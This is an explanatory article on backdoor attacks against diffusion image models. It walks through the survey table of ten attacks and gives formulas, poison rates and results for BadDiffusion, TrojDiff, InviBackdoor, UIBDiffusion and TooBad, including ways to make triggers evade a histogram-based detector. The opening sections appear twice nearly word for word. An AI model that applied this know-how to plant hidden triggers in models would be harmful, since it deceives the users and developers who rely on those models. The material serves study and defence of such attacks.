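# How backdoor attacks on diffusion models are classified: trigger, conditioning, what the attacker changes, and purpose

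## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model, and how does the 2024 survey table sort the attacks?

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into such a model. When the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, the model produces an output the attacker chose, called the target. Otherwise the model works normally, so someone who tests it without knowing the trigger gets ordinary images and has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

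Researchers began publishing backdoor attacks on diffusion models in 2022. An attacker may hide the trigger in the noise or in a written prompt, and may change the mathematics of training or only put altered pictures in the training data. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2025), a survey first circulated as a preprint in August 2024, sorts ten of these attacks in one table. The table's columns refer to parts of a diffusion model and its training, such as the loss function and the diffusion processes.

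### How a diffusion model trains and generates

Training needs a collection of real images and a fixed rule for spoiling them. Write x₀ for a clean image, which to the computer is a long list of pixel values. At each of T steps, often a thousand, the rule shrinks the current values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning independent random numbers from a bell curve. A schedule of small numbers βₜ sets how much noise enters at step t. This is the forward process, and it contains nothing to learn. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, one can also jump from the clean image to any step directly:

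xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to step t. ᾱₜ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0, so almost nothing of the original image remains by the last step. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, the noisy image is half the original plus about 0.87 times the noise.

The reverse process goes from noise back to an image, and this is the part the model has to learn. No formula can recover the clean image from a noisy one alone, since many clean images could have led to it. A neural network called the denoiser therefore estimates the noise. It is usually a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again, though many newer models use a transformer. To train it, the developer takes an image, picks a step t at random, draws some noise ε, makes xₜ with the formula above and has the network predict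 ε from xₜ and t. The loss function is the average squared error of that prediction, which I write with ε̂ for the network's output:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Training adjusts the network's weights to make L small.

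## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model, and how does the 2024 survey table sort the attacks?

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into such a model. The model works normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. It then produces an output the attacker also chose, called the target. Someone who tests the model without knowing the trigger gets ordinary images and has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

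Researchers began publishing backdoor attacks on diffusion models in 2022. Some attacks hide the trigger in the noise, and others hide it in a written prompt. Some change the mathematics of training, while others only add altered pictures to the training data. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2025), a survey first released as a preprint in August 2024, sorts ten of these attacks in one table. The table's columns refer to parts of a diffusion model and its training, such as the loss function and the diffusion processes.

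### How a diffusion model trains and generates

Training needs a collection of real images and a fixed rule for spoiling them. Write x₀ for a clean image, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values. At each of T steps, often a thousand, the rule shrinks the current values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning independent random numbers from a bell curve. A schedule of small numbers βₜ sets how much noise enters at step t. This is the forward process, and it contains nothing to learn. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, one can also jump from the clean image to any step directly:

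xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to step t. That product starts close to 1 and falls towards 0, so almost nothing of the original image remains by the last step. When the product is 0.25, for example, the noisy image is 0.5 times the original plus about 0.87 times the noise.

The reverse process goes from noise back to an image, and this is the part the model has to learn. No formula can recover the clean image from a noisy one alone, since many clean images could have led to it. A neural network called the denoiser therefore estimates the noise. It is usually a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again, though many newer models use a transformer. To train it, the developer takes an image, picks a step t at random, draws some noise ε, makes xₜ with the formula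 above and has the network predict ε from xₜ and t. With ε̂ for the network's prediction, the loss function is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Training adjusts the network's weights to make L small.

Generation starts from pure noise at step T. A noise estimate also gives an estimate of the clean image, because the forward formula can run in the other direction:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

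From heavy noise this first guess is little more than a blur. The sampler, the numerical rule that applies the denoiser, therefore mixes the guess with noise again at a slightly lower level and repeats the whole operation:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · z

The last term adds fresh noise z, scaled by σₜ. After T rounds, the result is an image determined by the starting noise, the noise added along the way and the denoiser's learned responses to both. An attacker who controls training can shape those responses.

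### The model categories in the table

Truong and colleagues' table has a column for the kind of diffusion model each attack works on, with six names in it. A denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) follows the procedure above with a positive σₜ, so each step adds some new randomness. A denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) uses the same trained denoiser but sets σₜ to zero, so the same starting noise always yields the same image. The DDIM sampler can also skip steps, and using only every second step halves the sampling time.

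A noise conditioned score network (NCSN) learns the score, which is the direction of change that would make a noisy image more probable, and moves the image that way in small, slightly random steps. This is close to noise prediction, because for the forward process above, the score is the predicted noise multiplied by −1/√(1 − ᾱₜ). Models in the stochastic differential equation (SDE) category replace the separate steps with continuous time and generate an image by solving an equation numerically from the noisy end to the clean one.

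A latent diffusion model (LDM) compresses each image with a separate network and runs the diffusion on the compressed version, which saves a lot of computation. A decoder then turns the result back into pixels. Half of the attacks in the table target Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of latent diffusion models that make images from text.

Basic DDPMs are unconditional. They receive only noise, so a model trained on faces returns an arbitrary face. A conditional model also receives an input c, such as a prompt or an image, and its denoiser computes ε̂(xₜ, t, c). In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, which enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. There the network computes a query from each region of the half-finished image, compares it with a key computed from each prompt vector, and adds a blend of the prompt's values, weighted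 by how well the query and keys match. The text encoder runs once, before denoising begins, while cross-attention runs at every step. The U-Net receives only the vectors, so changing the text encoder can alter every picture without any change to the U-Net.

### From wrong labels to whole pictures

Backdoor research began with classifiers, which take an image and return one label from a fixed list. In BadNets, an influential attack from 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and gives them a false label. The trained classifier then assigns that label to any image with the patch and classifies other images correctly.

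A diffusion model outputs an entire image, so an attacker has far more targets to choose from than with a classifier. The target can be one exact picture, a cat in place of a dog, a change of artistic style, or a brand on a coffee cup. *BackdoorDM*, a NeurIPS 2025 benchmark that covers nine attacks and four defences, distinguishes five types of target for diffusion models and only one for classifiers.

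The input also differs, because an unconditional model receives no photograph on which to put a patch. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, the paper that introduced the attack BadDiffusion, solved this by adding the pattern to the starting noise. They trained a model on celebrity faces so that ordinary noise produced faces, while noise containing a faint pair of eyeglasses produced a picture of a cat. Truong and colleagues call this mixture of pattern and Gaussian noise a "noisy trigger". An attack on a classifier mainly changes training images and their labels, but Chou and colleagues also had to change the diffusion steps on which the model trained so that a long chain of denoising steps would produce the cat.

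In a text-to-image model, the trigger is normally part of the prompt. It can be an emoji, a foreign letter that looks like a Latin one, a phrase such as "beautiful car", or a common word. Users are unlikely to type a rare character by accident, so mostly people who know about that kind of trigger will set off the backdoor. If the trigger is a common word such as "coffee", users who have never heard of the attack will set it off too.

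Truong and colleagues describe uses for both. An attacker could plant violent or otherwise sensitive images in the model behind a reputable company's service and publish the trigger, so that anyone could produce them under the company's name. An attacker could also make a model return Starbucks images whenever a prompt mentions coffee, as free advertising.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial attack, although surveys often treat the two together. A backdoor attacker creates a weakness during training and knows in advance which input will exploit it. An adversarial attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input that makes it fail, such as an image with a tiny perturbation or a prompt with a few odd characters at the end.

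### What the attacker wants and how researchers measure it

Chou and colleagues give the attacker two aims. *Utility* means that the backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one as long as the trigger is absent. *Specificity* means that it reliably produces the target when the trigger is present. In a follow-up paper, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, extended the attack to many more kinds of diffusion model, starting from an objective that combines both aims. Training should maximise

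η_c · log p(x₀) + η_p · log p(x₀*)

where x₀ is clean data, x₀* is the target, p is the probability the model gives to each, and the two weights η_c and η_p set how much each aim counts. The first term stands for utility and the second for specificity.

The usual measure of utility is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image into a vector of features, and the researcher computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set. The distance between the sets is

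FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. For their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny 32-by-32-pixel pictures, Chou and colleagues compared 10,000 images from the backdoored model with the 50,000 training images. Since they generated those images without the trigger, the resulting FID carries no information about what the model does when the trigger is there.

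Specificity is easy to measure if the target is one fixed picture. Chou and colleagues fed their model 10,000 samples of noise with the trigger added and measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference in pixel values between each output and the target. A low MSE means the output is a near-exact copy of the target. They found the same trend with a structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images instead of single pixels.

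MSE is of no use when the target is "some cat" or "anything in the style of a watercolour", because two images that both fit the target can differ in every pixel. Researchers then report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that yield the target. An image classifier commonly decides which outputs match the target, and the success rate is only as reliable as the method used to decide. Truong and colleagues report a success rate above 99% for the attack TrojDiff on CIFAR-10 and on a set of celebrity faces, with a rise in FID of only 0.20, which means the attack barely reduced image quality by that measure.

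The CLIP score is another metric for text-to-image models. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and a fitting caption close together in the same vector space. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Two papers that report a CLIP score may be measuring different things, because it measures utility when clean outputs are compared with their own prompts and specificity when triggered outputs are compared with a description of the target.

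### Two threat models

A threat model sets out what the attacker can and cannot do. Most work on diffusion backdoors assumes one of two situations.

In the first, a user downloads a model that the attacker has trained. Large models are expensive to train, so developers routinely adapt a published one. Chou and colleagues give the example of Waifu Diffusion, which a third party made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, or training it further on more data. An attacker could release a backdoored model in the same way. Chou and colleagues assume that the user computes FID and similar scores and accepts the model only if they are as good as advertised.

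That check gives little protection. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean CIFAR-10 model with their attack, and the backdoored model had a better FID than the original when the poison rate (the share of altered training examples) was below 30%. On larger pictures of faces, FID improved by 10% even at a poison rate of 50%. The attack also takes little computation. Fine-tuning took 50 passes through the data, and sometimes 10 were enough, compared with 400 for training from scratch.

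An attacker of this kind controls all of training, including the data, the loss function, the schedule and the forward process, but not how people use the model after they download it. Any user can enter a prompt that contains a trigger. Image-generation software normally draws the starting noise at random, however, so a trigger in the noise works only if somebody deliberately supplies the altered noise.

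In the second situation, the attacker has much less control. A developer uses their own code to train a model on images and captions collected from the internet, and the attacker has got some altered examples into the collection. The attacker cannot change the loss function, the forward process or the length of training. An attacker who trains the whole model can also set the poison rate to 5% or 50%, while one who plants pictures on the web has to get enough of them into the dataset to reach a given rate. If the dataset has billions of images, even a fraction of a percent is a large number of pictures.

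### The table and its columns

Truong and colleagues define two of their headings in the table's caption. "Trigger type" is the modality in which the attacker embeds the trigger, with one column for images and one for text. Image triggers include patterns in the starting noise. "Denoising condition" indicates whether the attack supports models that take a condition such as a prompt, with one column for unconditional models and one for conditional models. An attack can have ticks in both columns under either heading.

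Three columns come under the heading "required manipulated components", the things an attacker must change for the attack to work:

- **Training dataset:** the attacker adds, alters or relabels training examples.
- **Loss function:** the attacker changes the quantity that training minimises, for instance by adding a term that rewards the target whenever the trigger is present.
- **Diffusion processes:** the attacker changes the forward rule for the poisoned examples, so that they drift towards the trigger instead of towards pure noise, and changes the reverse process to match.

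These columns show which attacks are possible under each threat model. Someone who can only plant data is limited to attacks whose only tick in this group is under training dataset. The last two columns give the model category and the main application, which in most rows is the task the model performs.

The ten attacks differ in method. BadDiffusion adds a visible pattern to the starting noise, and TrojDiff blends a whole picture into it. VillanDiffusion generalises BadDiffusion to other models and samplers, and InviBackdoor learns a trigger that people can hardly see. BiBadDiff relies on mislabelled training images. BAGM makes the model draw generic food and drink as branded products. RickRolling retrains the text encoder, while BadT2I retrains the U-Net to swap objects or styles. SBD spreads the features of a copyrighted picture across many harmless-looking training images, and PaaS misuses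 personalisation, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few photographs.

The entries below follow the 2024 preprint. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey in 2025.

| Attack | Trigger type | Denoising condition | Training dataset | Loss function | Diffusion processes | Model category | Main application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Image | Unconditional | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | DDPM | Image generation |
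| TrojDiff | Image | Unconditional | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | DDPM, DDIM | Image generation |
| VillanDiffusion | Image, text | Both | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | DDPM, DDIM, NCSN, SDE | Text-to-image, image generation, inpainting |
| InviBackdoor | Image, text | Both | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | DDPM, DDIM | Image generation |
| BiBadDiff | Text | Conditional | ✓ | | | DDPM, LDM | Text-to-image generation |
| BAGM | Text | Conditional | ✓ | | | Stable Diffusion | Text-to-image generation |
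| RickRolling | Text | Conditional | ✓ | ✓ | | Stable Diffusion | Text-to-image generation |
| BadT2I | Text | Conditional | ✓ | ✓ | | Stable Diffusion | Text-to-image generation |
| SBD | Text | Conditional | ✓ | | | Stable Diffusion | Copyright infringement |
| PaaS | Text | Conditional | ✓ | ✓ | | Stable Diffusion | Text-to-image generation |

In the VillanDiffusion row, inpainting means filling in a missing or damaged part of an image. The row has double entries because Chou and colleagues describe two versions of the attack, one that puts image triggers into unconditional models and one that puts caption triggers into text-to-image models.

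Every attack in the table requires a change to the training data. Seven also require a change to the loss function, and four require a change to the diffusion processes. Those four are the only ones that use image triggers or work on unconditional models. Text triggers and conditional models also always appear together, in eight of the ten rows.

The survey's text groups the attacks by the part of the system through which the backdoor enters, a grouping that has no column in the table. Truong and colleagues discuss BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion and InviBackdoor as attacks on the denoising model. They place RickRolling, BadT2I, BiBadDiff and SBD under the conditional model, the component that encodes the prompt, and PaaS and BAGM under personalisation.

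## How does an attack put its trigger in the starting noise?

In Truong and colleagues' table, the four attacks that can hide a trigger in the starting noise are also the only four that change the diffusion processes. An attack that puts its trigger in the noise has to change these processes, as well as the dataset and the loss function.

### Why altered pictures are not enough

Suppose an attacker wants noise with a grey box in it to produce a picture of a hat, but only adds copies of that picture to the training data. The ordinary forward process turns every picture, including the hats, into the same kind of noise, which averages zero at every pixel. The trained model would then draw a hat from ordinary noise about as often as hats occur in the data. The grey box would make no difference, because the denoiser never received noise with a box in it during training.

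Attacks on classifiers avoid this problem because the attacker can edit both an image and its label. Diffusion training data does not pair starting noise with finished pictures. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, give this as one reason an earlier attack on other image generators does not work on diffusion models. Only the forward process connects a picture to the noise it turns into, so the attacker has to change that process for the poisoned examples to make the picture of the hat turn into noise with a grey box in it.

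The denoiser normally predicts the noise ε, and the sampler subtracts part of that prediction at every step. If the noisy image also contains a trigger, subtracting only ε leaves the trigger in the picture, so the ordinary training procedure is no longer suitable. BadDiffusion solves this by training the denoiser to include some of the trigger in its prediction, which requires a new loss function. TrojDiff instead subtracts the trigger in the sampler.

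### How BadDiffusion changes the forward process and the loss

Chou and colleagues select a share of the training images to poison. BadDiffusion pastes the trigger g, such as a grey box, over part of each selected image x and leaves the rest of x alone. With a mask M that is 1 where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere, the resulting trigger image is

r = M · g + (1 − M) · x

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The altered forward process starts from the target picture y and ends in noise around r:

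x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The first and last terms are the ordinary forward process with the target y as the clean image. The middle term fades in the trigger image r as the target fades out. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, x′ₜ is half the target plus half the trigger image plus about 0.87 times the noise. By the last step ᾱₜ is almost 0, so x′ₜ is approximately r + ε, which is noise of the usual strength centred on r instead of zero.

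A single step of the process is

x′ₜ = √αₜ · x′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − √αₜ) · r + √βₜ · ε

Subtracting r from both sides makes this easier to read:

x′ₜ − r = √αₜ · (x′ₜ₋₁ − r) + √βₜ · ε

That is the ordinary forward step, applied to x′ − r. BadDiffusion's poisoned process is thus an ordinary diffusion whose zero point has moved to r. (One line of the published paper has √(1 − ᾱₜ) as the coefficient of r in the formula for x′ₜ. That does not agree with the single-step rule, whereas 1 − √ᾱₜ does.)

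The loss follows from the same observation. With the amount of fresh noise that a DDPM uses, the sampling step simplifies to

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ + σₜ · z

For a poisoned example, the correct step has the same form but applies to x′ − r. Leaving out the fresh noise, it is

x′ₜ₋₁ = r + (x′ₜ − r − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √αₜ

The user's sampler has no r in it, so the denoiser's prediction has to make up the difference. Setting the two steps equal and solving for ε̂ gives

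ε̂ = ε + mₜ · r, where mₜ = (1 − √αₜ) · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

On clean examples the loss stays as it was. On poisoned examples it becomes

L = average of ‖ε + mₜ · r − ε̂(x′ₜ, t)‖²

Since 1 − αₜ equals (1 − √αₜ)(1 + √αₜ), the multiple simplifies to mₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ). In the usual schedule, βₜ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At step 1, √(1 − ᾱₜ) is 0.01 and the denominator is almost 2, so mₜ is about 0.005. It reaches 0.16 at step 100, 0.48 at step 500 and 0.50 at step 1,000. In heavy noise, the denoiser therefore has to predict the noise plus about half the trigger image. The sampler scales that prediction down before subtracting it, so the first step of generation removes about 1% of the trigger image. Later steps gradually replace the rest with the target.

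To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger g to ordinary noise and runs the standard DDPM sampler. The user's software needs no changes because the attack changes the mathematics only during training.

### How well BadDiffusion works

Chou and colleagues tested two triggers on CIFAR-10, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 pixels wide on a picture 32 pixels wide. They paired these triggers with five targets and varied the poison rate from 5% to 90%. They conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough for most pairs of trigger and target.

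The figures for the grey box and the hat are less favourable. A clean model never draws the hat, and its outputs have an MSE of 0.241 against it. At a 5% poison rate, the backdoored model's MSE was 0.158, and its structural similarity to the hat was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If every output is either the hat or some unrelated picture, both figures suggest that the attack worked about a third of the time. The MSE fell to 0.007 at a 10% poison rate and to about 0.00001 at 20%. Without the trigger, FID was worse than the original model's 14.8 only at the highest poison rate, 90%, where it was 19.

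On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity face images 256 pixels wide, a poison rate of 20% was enough for the eyeglasses trigger to produce the target image of a cat, with an MSE of 0.003.

Trigger size also mattered. The MSE for the hat was 0.013 with a grey box 18 pixels wide, but 0.233 with a box 4 pixels wide, which is hardly different from a clean model's. Size mattered less for the stop sign.

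### TrojDiff: weaker noise and more kinds of target

BadDiffusion adds its trigger to noise of full strength. TrojDiff turns the noise down to make room for the trigger. With δ for the trigger picture and γ for a number between 0 and 1, the starting noise is

x = (1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues blended a picture of Hello Kitty into the noise with γ at 0.6, so the input was 40% Hello Kitty and 60% noise. They blended the picture instead of adding it because diffusion models work with values scaled to roughly −1 to 1, and adding it would change that range.

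The attack can also use a patch, such as a white square in the bottom right corner. In that case, γ is 1 outside the patch, which leaves the noise there unchanged, and 0.1 inside it, which makes the square almost white.

The forward process for poisoned examples starts from a target x₀ and ends in this mixture:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · (γ · ε + μ), where μ = (1 − γ) · δ

The denoiser still learns to predict plain ε, though from an altered input. To remove the trigger, TrojDiff changes the sampler's estimate of the clean image:

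x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · (γ · ε̂ + μ)) / √ᾱₜ

The trigger appears in this formula as μ, so the attacker needs special sampling code to produce the target. Chou and colleagues criticised TrojDiff for this requirement in their VillanDiffusion paper. Truong and colleagues' table gives BadDiffusion and TrojDiff the same three ticks. Its column for diffusion processes does not show that only TrojDiff requires the attacker to control generation as well as training.

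TrojDiff does offer a wider choice of targets. According to *Diff-Cleanse* (2024), a paper on finding and removing these backdoors, BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion only produce one fixed image. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of target:

- **A class the model already knows:** horses for a model trained on CIFAR-10, or smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths for one trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.
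- **A class from outside the training data:** the handwritten digit 8.
- **One fixed image:** a picture of Mickey Mouse.

The table gives their results for DDPMs, with the blended trigger first and the patch second. FID refers to images generated without the trigger.

| Training data | Target | FID | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Horses | 4.74 / 4.70 | 90.1% / 79.3% success |
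| CIFAR-10 | Digit 8 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 99.3% / 99.8% success |
| CIFAR-10 | Mickey Mouse | 4.59 / 4.63 | MSE 0.00001 / 0.00002 |
| CelebA | Made-up, smiling faces | 5.44 / 5.86 | 96.9% / 92.4% success |
| CelebA | Digit 8 | 5.67 / 5.43 | 99.2% / 99.7% success |
| CelebA | Mickey Mouse | 5.62 / 5.98 | MSE 0.00001 / 0.00027 |

The success rate above 99% that Truong and colleagues quote for TrojDiff is therefore the rate for the digit 8. The rate for horses, 90.1%, is lower partly because Chen and colleagues measured it with a classifier that recognised only 90.0% of real horse pictures, so 90.1% is about as high as could be expected.

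The small rise in FID also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Chen and colleagues started from a downloaded CIFAR-10 model with an FID of 3.18. Further training on clean data alone raised it to 4.60, which they used as their baseline. The backdoor itself therefore raised FID only slightly, but a user comparing the backdoored model with the original would see FID rise from 3.18 to as much as 4.81.

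TrojDiff has no poison rate in BadDiffusion's sense. When the target is a class already in the training data, such as horses, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, each training step uses the examples of that class twice, once normally and once with the trigger. For the other targets, the attacker adds a separate set of target pictures.

The balance between trigger and noise affected how well the attack worked. The success rate for horses dropped to 83.4% with γ at 0.9, because the triggered noise looked too much like ordinary noise. With γ at 0.3, too little randomness was left, and traces of Hello Kitty appeared in the outputs. The smallest patch tested, size 1, did much worse than any larger one because the model could not easily distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise. When the patch contained no noise, a grey square stayed in the corner of the finished pictures, and the share of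 outputs that resembled real handwritten eights fell from 75.3% to 40.1%.

### Triggers that people cannot see

Anyone who looks at the starting noise can see Hello Kitty or a grey box in it, and software can detect even a blended trigger without searching for a pattern. The detector in *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares a histogram of the noise values with that of ordinary Gaussian noise. It flags the noise if the difference is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean noise. It detected 100% of the triggers from earlier attacks.

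TrojDiff's formula shows why this is easy. With γ at 0.6, the noise has a variance of 0.36, and Hello Kitty contributes at most 0.4 to any value. The average squared value is at most 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, compared with 1 in ordinary noise. Sui and colleagues then trained a trigger to keep the histogram normal, and nearly 100% of the inputs that contained it passed the group's own detector. A histogram ignores where in the picture each value is, so a trigger can pass this test and still be visible to a person. An invisible trigger can also fail the test.

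InviBackdoor makes the trigger invisible by limiting how far it can change any value. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, let the computer search for the pattern instead of choosing one by hand. The search has two levels, one inside the other. The inner level keeps the denoiser fixed and looks for the trigger δ that brings the generated picture closest to the target y:

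minimise ‖S(ε + δ) − y‖², with no value of δ larger than C

Here S stands for the whole sampling run, from starting noise to finished picture, and the values in δ can range from −C to C. The outer level keeps δ fixed and trains the denoiser, with the ordinary loss on clean examples and a BadDiffusion-style loss on poisoned ones. Training alternates between the two levels, so the trigger and the model adapt to each other. The inner level takes a lot of compute because it runs the sampler repeatedly. On a single graphics card, training took about 3 days for CIFAR-10 and 12 days for CelebA-HQ.

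With the limit C at 0.2 and a poison rate of 5%, the CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 11.76, against 12.80 for a clean model, and an MSE of 0.003. On CelebA-HQ, reaching an MSE of 0.005 took a poison rate of 30%. When Li and colleagues halved the limit to 0.1, the attack on CIFAR-10 still worked, with an MSE between 0.002 and 0.003. This limit gave the worst result of the four they compared, though loosening it did not improve the result steadily.

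Li and colleagues also made a version that draws a new trigger for every image from a Gaussian distribution centred on δ. The MSE fell to 0.00002. But as written, their formula adds a second layer of full-strength noise, which doubles the variance of the input. The result may look like noise to a person, but a histogram should show the larger variance.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes its trigger from research on fooling image classifiers. The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a classifier give the wrong answer for most of the pictures it is added to. Han, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to produce this pattern, using a classifier to test it, and then used the pattern as the trigger in VillanDiffusion's training method. Finding the trigger does not involve the diffusion model, so the same pattern can be used for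 many models.

Han and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 100% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion with a visible trigger. On CIFAR-10, their trigger changed values by at most 0.04, compared with 0.47 for earlier triggers. An adversarial pattern made with the original method succeeded only 43.75% of the time, so faintness alone does not explain the result. Han and colleagues call theirs the first imperceptible backdoor attack on diffusion models, but Li and colleagues had published InviBackdoor earlier the same year.

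TooBad, from June 2026, goes back to the diffusion model itself to find the trigger. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, noticed that some triggers worked better and faster than others under identical training. Before any poisoning, they therefore look for a pattern that already pushes a clean model towards the target. They minimise

average of ‖√ᾱₜ · y + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε − D(ε + δ, t)‖²

where D(ε + δ, t) is what the clean model has made of the triggered noise by the time it gets down to step t. The other two terms are the target with the amount of noise that belongs to step t. If the two sides match, generation is already on course for the target, and the later training has less to change. Truong and Le also limit the size of each value in δ and the number of values it may alter.

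The search took about 5 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 2 hours for the training that inserts the backdoor. At a poison rate of 5%, TooBad came close to 100% success after 3 to 5 passes through the data. Truong and Le found that the earlier attacks needed 30 to 50 passes.

### Visibility, poison rate and success

Truong and Le ran all three of these methods on CIFAR-10, with the hat as the target. VillanDiffusion used a visible stop sign. The success rates were:

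| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

When the attacker altered 0.2% of the training pictures (100 of 50,000), TooBad still succeeded about two thirds of the time with a cat or a stop sign as the target.

The 16% for UIBDiffusion is far below the 100% that Han and colleagues reported at the same poison rate and with the same kind of target. Truong and Le say they followed the published settings for making the trigger. The two teams also reported different rates for VillanDiffusion, 56% and 38%, so differences in training or in what counts as a success may explain some of the gap. Each team was comparing its own new attack with older ones. The 100% figure is doubtful until another team repeats the comparison.

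Truong and Le describe a conflict between attack success, a low poison rate, stealth and short training. Raising the poison rate makes an attack more reliable but can spoil ordinary outputs, and a fainter trigger usually needs more poisoned examples. They present TooBad as a way to improve all four at once.

A low poison rate is a limited advantage here because the attacker in Truong and Le's threat model carries out the fine-tuning and can choose any rate. They argue that attackers can usually poison only a small part of the data, but TooBad still needs the altered forward process and loss, so planting 100 pictures in another developer's dataset would not be enough to insert this backdoor.

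There is also a statistical limit on how faint a trigger in the noise can be. Adding a fixed pattern δ shifts the noise in one direction by the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Ordinary noise varies in that direction with a standard deviation of 1. InviBackdoor limits its trigger to a small change of 0.2 per value, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the trigger's length can be up to 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11. Ordinary noise almost never shifts that far.

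TooBad's trigger is much shorter. Truong and Le let it alter at most a fifth of the values, by at most 0.15 each, so its length is at most 3.7 and triggered noise overlaps with ordinary noise. Any test that detects 98% of triggered noise will also flag at least about 5% of ordinary noise, and a diffusion model is subject to the same limit. By this calculation, a TooBad model with a 98% success rate should draw the hat from at least one in twenty ordinary starting points, and a user who generates a hundred pictures would probably see a few hats. UIBDiffusion's trigger has a length of only 1.8 when measured on pictures, so the overlap would be larger unless the attack adds the trigger to the noise at greater strength.

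### Who controls the starting noise?

All these results assume that somebody puts the trigger into the noise. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) object that attackers cannot reach the starting noise of a model on a victim's machine, so such attacks have little practical value, however well hidden the trigger is. The trigger is also very unlikely to arise by chance. If it has length 11, fewer than one random draw of noise in fifty million would get even halfway to it. An attacker who could replace the noise on someone's computer would already be running code on it, and could display any picture without a backdoor.

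The person who enters the trigger need not be the victim. For example, an attacker could publish the trigger for a company's image service. This works only if the service accepts starting noise from its users. Many programs let people choose a seed, a number from which the software computes the noise, but choosing a seed does not let them draw a pattern into the noise. Aiken and colleagues mention an earlier attack, DevilDiffusion, that relies on uncommon seeds whose noise happens to contain the pattern.

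The objection is weaker when users supply a picture. BadDiffusion's threat model includes this case, since the trigger can be in "the initial noise or the initial image". People use diffusion models to clean up blurry photographs and fill in missing parts, and the photograph may come from a stranger. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 backdoor on pictures with added noise, missing lines and missing boxes. The model repaired the pictures unless they contained the trigger, a stop sign, in which case it returned the attacker's target.

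Invisible triggers have a clearer purpose in photographs than in random noise, because a stop sign added to a family photograph would be conspicuous. Li and colleagues attacked a model that fills in the masked part of a photograph according to a written instruction. A small network made a different trigger for each photograph, with no value above 0.04 and no change inside the masked area, where any change would stand out. When the trigger was present, the model produced the hat regardless of the instruction. Its FID on untouched photographs was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for a clean model. Adding the backdoor took about half an hour of fine-tuning. A user could unknowingly activate it by editing a photograph that somebody else had prepared.

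In this version, however, the trigger is no longer in the starting noise. The photograph enters the denoiser as a separate input, and the target goes through the ordinary forward process:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(√ᾱₜ · y + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t, photograph + δ, mask, instruction)‖²

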